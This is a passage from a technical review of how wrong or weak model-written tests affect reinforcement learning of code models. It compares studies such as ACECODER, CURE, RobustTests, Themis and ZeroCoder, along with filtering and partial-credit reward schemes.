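Studies that used the model's own mistakes as reference answers differ on how harmful this is. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports results close to normal in most settings with up to 30% wrong answers. Above that, tolerance varied by subject. Qwen tolerated 70% wrong answers on mathematics and science problems, but its results on graph problems worsened at 50%. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found measurable drops in performance at 20–30% and no safe level. According to Gupta and Joshi, the average drop in that study grew from 1.5 points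 with 10% wrong answers to 9.8 points when all were wrong.

In mathematics, an attempt is rewarded by mistake if it matches a wrong reference answer. With an all-or-nothing code reward, a program that matches a wrong expected output must also pass every other test. Mistakes may therefore be rewarded less often in code, except when several tests are based on the same misreading of the problem.

*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence from code. It examines SWE-Gym, a collection of real software bugs whose human-written tests sometimes reject correct fixes, for instance because a test calls an internal function that the bug report never mentions. The researchers used two AI models to look for such tests, and counted a task as faulty only if they ran a reasonable alternative fix and the tests rejected it.

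Qwen3.5-9B attempted each of 512 sampled tasks eight times. Of the tasks it never solved, 74% had a test that rejected correct fixes, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. GRPO could learn almost nothing from the faulty tasks the model never solved, because every attempt earned zero. The faulty tasks it sometimes solved affected training more, supplying a fifth of the groups in which rewards differed. In those groups, a correct fix could receive a lower reward than another that happened to match a detail the model had no way of knowing.

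The researchers then trained the model on 512 audited tasks of similar difficulty. Over three runs, it scored 2.4 points higher on SWE-bench Verified and 2.7 points higher on SWE-bench Pro, another benchmark of software tasks, than when trained on the original sample. Replacing only the never-solved tasks brought no such gain. Persistent false negatives therefore seem to do the most harm when some programs can still earn the reward for the wrong reason. When a test's expected output is wrong, a faulty program can earn the reward by returning the same wrong answer.

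False positives made less difference here too. About a quarter of the passing fixes were wrong, but adding tests that caught a quarter of the wrong ones had no detectable effect on the final scores.

The comparison with generated tests is still imperfect. Many of the SWE-Gym tests required details that the bug report left out, so a correct fix could still pass by luck. But if a problem has only one right output, no correct program can pass a test that expects a different one.

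### The experiment that is missing

None of these studies keeps a controlled share of wrong expected outputs in the tests while training a model on code. The next section covers training on tests that models wrote, but those tests differ in inputs and difficulty as well as accuracy.

A direct experiment would take coding problems with trusted tests and replace some of the expected outputs with wrong ones throughout training. One version would use outputs that no program returns, and another would use outputs from plausible but faulty programs. Each version would need one run that rewards the fraction of tests passed and one that rewards only passing every test, because a single useless test affects the two rewards very differently.

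Two comparisons would help explain the results. Moving the same number of wrong outputs to randomly chosen problems at each visit would measure how much harm comes from the same problems having wrong outputs every time. Training without the affected problems would show whether wrong outputs do any harm beyond wasting the model's attempts. If they do not, discarding the problems on which every program fails would be enough. Otherwise, the tests that some faulty program passes would need checking first.

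## What happens when models are trained on tests written by models?

Models usually get better at programming when researchers train them on model-written tests, and in one experiment such tests worked about as well as trusted ones. But researchers rarely use the tests as written; most discard the tests that another program fails, or replace the expected outputs with those of a reference solution. Their results are therefore better evidence about weak inputs, which let wrong programs pass, than about wrong outputs.

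### Tests filtered by another model's program

*ACECODER* (Zeng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) built one of the first large training sets of model-written tests. It started with about 124,000 Python questions, each with a program that answered it. GPT-4o-mini turned each one into a new question in the style of LeetCode and wrote around 20 assertions for it. The model was prompted to return the question and the finished assertions in a fixed format with no place for working, so this is direct emission. It was also given the original program, but that program's outputs were not always correct for the new question.

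Many of the assertions were wrong. To remove them, the researchers had a stronger coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, write one program per question. They discarded every test that this program failed, then dropped questions with fewer than five tests left.

| | Before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 124,006 | 89,422 |
| Tests per question | 18.3 | 15.6 |
| Total tests | about 2.27 million | about 1.39 million |

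The filter kept about 61% of the tests. Because it also discards correct tests when the program is wrong, that share is not an estimate of how many expected outputs were correct.

The filter can also keep wrong tests. If program B from the leap-year example were the filter, it would keep the wrong test, 2000 → False, and remove the correct one, 2000 → True. Such a filter removes most arithmetic errors, but not misreadings that both models share. *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?* (2026) points out that CodeT depends on errors in code and tests being unrelated, and the same is true of this filter.

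The filter has one clear benefit for all-or-nothing rewards. For each question, at least one program passes all the remaining tests, so those tests cannot contradict one another.

Zeng and colleagues first used the tests to train a reward model, which scores a program from its text without running it. They trained it on pairs of programs in which the better one passed more than 80% of the tests and had a pass rate more than 40 percentage points above the other's. With 15 tests, a correct program could fail two whose expected outputs were wrong and still count as the better one.

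The researchers also trained a reward model on unfiltered tests. The table shows average scores across several benchmarks when each reward model chose among 16 programs.

| Programs written by | Single answer | Chosen, unfiltered tests | Chosen, filtered tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 40.9% | 45.2% | 47.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | 55.2% | 56.6% | 57.6% |

Even the unfiltered tests produced more than half of the improvement. Filtering added 2.5 points for Llama and 1.0 for Qwen, though it lowered Qwen's score on HumanEval Plus from 86.0% to 82.9%. Removing wrong outputs probably accounts for some of the difference, but filtering also removed whole questions, including ambiguous ones, and any inputs on which the 32-billion-parameter model's program failed.

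Zeng and colleagues then used the filtered tests for reinforcement learning, with an all-or-nothing reward. The gains were mostly smaller:

| Model | Before | Trained on test results | Trained on reward model's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 49.6% | 50.9% | 51.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | 55.2% | 55.9% | 55.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Base | 44.4% | 52.3% | 49.1% |

The exception is the base model, which had not been trained to follow instructions. After only 80 steps of training on test results, its score on HumanEval rose from 61.6% to 84.1%, but its score on LiveCodeBench's harder problems did not improve. Some of the gain may have come from the model learning to present its answers properly.

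The researchers did not repeat these runs with trusted or unfiltered tests, so the runs do not show how much harm the remaining wrong outputs did. The researchers also trained only on the quarter of questions with lower pass rates and more varied results. A wrong expected output lowers the pass rate, so this selection may have increased the share of questions with wrong outputs that the filter missed.

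### Generated tests in place of trusted ones

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct for 150 steps with trusted, labelled tests, and again with tests written by their 4-billion-parameter CURE model. The two versions improved by similar amounts at writing programs, writing tests and choosing among 16 programs. The researchers show this in a chart and do not give exact figures.

The test writer gave the correct output for 72.2% of its tests on CodeContests, the source of CURE's training problems, so perhaps a quarter of the expected outputs were wrong. With 16 tests per problem, a correct program would pass all of them only about 0.5% of the time, which would have made an all-or-nothing reward nearly useless.

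However, CURE rewards programs for the number of tests they pass. At this accuracy, a correct program would pass about 12 of 16 tests on average. A wrong one would pass about 5, if it passed correct and incorrect tests at the rates that Wang and colleagues measured for their 14-billion-parameter model. The gap is large even though many of the tests have wrong expected outputs. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* also found its tolerance for random flips in training with partial credit.

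The experiment is encouraging, but it still relied on trusted tests, because the 4-billion-parameter model needed them to learn to write tests. It also does not separate the effect of wrong outputs from the effect of weak inputs. For example, the generated tests may have had wrong outputs more often than the labelled ones but inputs that exposed more bugs, and the two differences could have cancelled out.

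### A comparison with corrected outputs

In their work on RobustTests, Zhang and colleagues compared several sources of tests by training a larger model, Qwen3-32B, on about 3,300 contest problems with roughly 40 tests each. One set of tests came from *CodeContests-O* (2026), a method that revises tests after running correct and incorrect programs on them. The table gives the LiveCodeBench scores after training.

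| Source of tests | Reward | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Model writes inputs and outputs directly | All-or-nothing | 65.75 |
| HardTests | All-or-nothing | 65.25 |
| CodeContests+ | All-or-nothing | 65.41 |
| CodeContests-O | All-or-nothing | 66.21 |
| RobustTests | All-or-nothing | 67.84 |
| RobustTests | Partial credit | 68.39 |

In the first row, directly written tests did as well as two sets whose outputs came from reference solutions. According to the paper's appendix, the researchers also validated and revised the directly written tests with the reference solution, so the comparison doesn't show whether wrong expected outputs do harm. *Code-A1* (2026), which trains a program writer and a test writer against each other, similarly replaces each wrong prediction with the reference solution's output before calculating the reward.

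In this comparison, inputs that a model wrote directly were about as useful for training as those from HardTests and CodeContests+, which use programs to generate them. This is surprising, because He and colleagues found that the better tests in HardTests improved reinforcement learning considerably. But differences of half a point could easily be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues also do not give the untrained model's score, so it is unclear how much any of these tests helped.

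The tests in RobustTests target specific bugs. A model writes nearly correct programs, then writes tests they should fail. The reference solution supplies the expected outputs, and the researchers discard any test that catches none of the faulty programs. They group the remaining tests by which programs each one catches and choose tests from every group. With the same all-or-nothing reward, training on these tests scored 2.4 points higher than training on CodeContests+. Since reference solutions supplied the outputs in both cases, the gain probably came from better inputs.

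Recomputing the outputs does not help if an input breaks the problem's rules. In one of the paper's examples, six points are joined in a line, and the input gives the sum of each point's distances to the others. The task is to find the length of each link, which must be a whole number. The model wrote an input with the sums 15, 12, 9, 9, 12 and 15, which no whole-number lengths can produce. The researchers replaced the model's output with the reference solution's.

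However, no output could be right. Moving from the first point to the second brings you closer to five points by the length of the first link and takes you farther from one point by the same length, so the sum should fall by four times that length. It falls by 3, so the link would have to be 0.75 long.

Zhang and colleagues discuss a similar invalid test that rejected correct programs. Their validator rejected about 30% of the generated tests, but they found on inspection that about 10% of the tests it accepted were still invalid. Without the validator, the score with an all-or-nothing reward fell from 67.84 to 66.02. According to *CodeContests-O*, the tests in CodeContests+ reject about 14% of correct programs, even though a correct solution produced the tests' expected outputs.

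### Training on weak tests

In *Themis*, Ye, Liu and colleagues studied the opposite error, where tests accept programs they should reject. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct on KodCode, a dataset whose questions, solutions and tests all came from models. In one run they used 10,000 random questions. In another they first removed questions that were easy or had few tests. In a third they also added tests from Themis, in which a model writes programs that generate inputs and a reference solution supplies the outputs.

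| Training data | LiveCodeBench | HumanEval Plus |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.9% | 84.1% |
| Random KodCode questions | 16.4% | 82.1% |
| Filtered KodCode questions | 17.5% | 83.6% |
| Filtered questions with Themis tests | 19.4% | 84.8% |

With random questions, the average reward quickly rose to nearly 1. Almost every program passed, so most advantages were close to zero and the model learned little. Wrong expected outputs would have kept the rewards low, so the high rewards suggest weak test inputs instead. Easy questions could also explain them, but the improvement from adding Themis tests to the filtered questions suggests that weak inputs were at least part of the problem.

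Ye and colleagues also compared Themis with the original tests in TACO, where about 40% of problems have five tests or fewer. The original tests caught 89.3% of a set of wrong programs, and the best version of Themis caught 95.6%. Four models each scored 0.6 to 1.4 points higher on LiveCodeBench when trained on Themis tests instead of the originals. Better inputs are the most likely reason, but He and colleagues found that TACO's original tests also rejected about a fifth of correct programs, so rejecting fewer correct programs may also have contributed.

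### Adding each kind of error separately

*AceReason-Nemotron* (2025), a paper on a family of reasoning models, comes closest to separating the two effects. Its experiments used an all-or-nothing reward and added different kinds of faulty problems to the training data.

To study false negatives, they added problems whose tests they could not verify or whose official solution failed at least one test. The model then stopped improving at a lower level. The researchers suspect that it learned to avoid correct algorithms that the faulty tests had rejected, and then could not use them on new problems. If rewards are compared within a group of programs, a model can learn to avoid a correct algorithm this way only when another program in the group passes.

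To study false positives, they added problems with weak tests. They concluded that both kinds of error can seriously harm training, with effects ranging from an early plateau to complete collapse. False positives did much less harm in Zhang's MBPP experiment, described in the previous section, but training improved those small models only slightly in any case.

These runs still don't isolate the effect of wrong expected outputs. An official solution can also fail because it is too slow or because the test accepts only one of several right answers, and the added problems may have been harder than the rest.

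### When partial credit helps

In the experiments described in the first section, Li and colleagues found no reliable advantage for pass-rate rewards, even though partial credit is an obvious remedy for wrong outputs. Pass rates helped DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B early in training, but the advantage later disappeared. Giving more weight to difficult tests did not help, and neither did switching to an all-or-nothing reward a third of the way through.

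To find out why, the researchers examined 392 problems on which none of the model's 16 sampled programs passed every test. Partial credit should be most useful on these problems. For each one, the researchers got a correct program from a stronger model. They then made one small update using pass-rate rewards and measured whether their own model became more likely to write the correct program.

The probability hardly changed. When the group also included a rewritten version of the correct program with a reward of 1, the update made the correct program noticeably more likely.

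Li and colleagues explain this by showing that partly correct programs push the model in conflicting directions. One problem asks for the product, modulo 12345, of all the other numbers in a grid for each position. A program that multiplied all the numbers and then divided passed 84% of the tests before it ran out of time. Another program was closer to a good solution but had a logical error and passed fewer tests. The pass-rate reward reinforced the first program and discouraged the second. On 57% of the 392 problems, at least one unhelpful program had a positive advantage while a helpful one had a negative advantage.

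This argument applies to problems that are too hard for the model, where no program in the group is correct. If every program fails because of a wrong expected output, some of them may be correct and pass all the other tests. Their pass rates will then be among the highest in the group, and the update will push the model toward them, much as it did when Li and colleagues added a correct program. Their result is therefore weak evidence against partial credit when tests are wrong. It still applies if the problem is also too hard, and pass rates can favor a wrong program if it and several tests are based on the same misreading of the problem.

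As a compromise, Zhang and colleagues give a program full reward if it passes every test and a tenth of its pass rate otherwise. The table shows the resulting advantages for the earlier GRPO example with eight programs and five tests. The near miss is the program that fails only the fifth test when that test is right.

| Fifth test | Two correct programs | Near miss |
|---|---|---|
| Right output | +1.73 | −0.50 |
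| Wrong output that no program returns | +1.13 | +1.13 |
| Wrong output that the near miss returns | −0.29 | +2.64 |

When the test is right, the near miss gets a negative advantage, whereas a plain pass-rate reward gave it +0.73. When no program returns the wrong output, the compromise works like a plain pass-rate reward, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation and so cancels the effect of shrinking all the rewards to a tenth. This may be why Zhang and colleagues got similar results with any fraction from 0.05 to 0.20, but clearly worse ones with zero. If the near miss returns the wrong output, it earns the full reward, so the compromise does not help.

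The researchers tested the compromise on three sets of tests:

| Tests | All-or-nothing | Partial credit | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests+ | 65.41 | 66.30 | 0.89 |
| RobustTests | 67.84 | 68.39 | 0.55 |
| RobustTests without the validator | 66.02 | 67.21 | 1.19 |

Partial credit helped most without the validator, when more invalid tests remained. This fits the idea that partial credit reduces the effect of false negatives, although the gains differ by little more than half a point. Most of the errors came from invalid inputs, so the experiment does not directly show how well partial credit works when a model miscalculates the expected outputs.

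### Rewarding agreement

Another remedy is to work out which programs are probably correct before rewarding them. *ZeroCoder* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained one model to write both programs and tests, without any trusted tests or solutions. It ran every program on every test, then used a selection method such as CodeT or B4 to choose a group of programs based on which programs passed which tests. Programs in that group earned a reward of 1 and the others 0. A correct program could therefore earn the reward even if it failed some wrong tests.

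Training with B4 raised Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct's score for writing programs by 14.5% in relative terms. B4's fixed assumptions became less accurate as the model's programs and tests changed during training. Using as few as ten labelled problems to keep adjusting those assumptions raised the gain to 21.6%, close to the result of training with trusted tests. The researchers prompted the model for assertions but did not tell it to work out the outputs first.

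The test writer earned a point if a program from the selected group passed its test. It earned a second reward, meant to discourage weak inputs, based on how many slightly altered versions of that program the test caught. As printed, the formula gives this second reward even when the selected program fails the test. A test with a wrong output would usually fail all the altered versions too, and so earn the full second reward, which is worth 1.5 by the end of training. A correct test that caught 30% of them would earn only 1.45 in total. The model's tests still improved, so either the code handles this case differently or the problem did not matter much in practice.

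Wrong expected outputs and weak test inputs both affect ZeroCoder's rewards, so its results do not show how much harm each does. Like CodeT, the method can choose the wrong group of programs when many are based on the same misreading of the problem, and training then reinforces the mistake.
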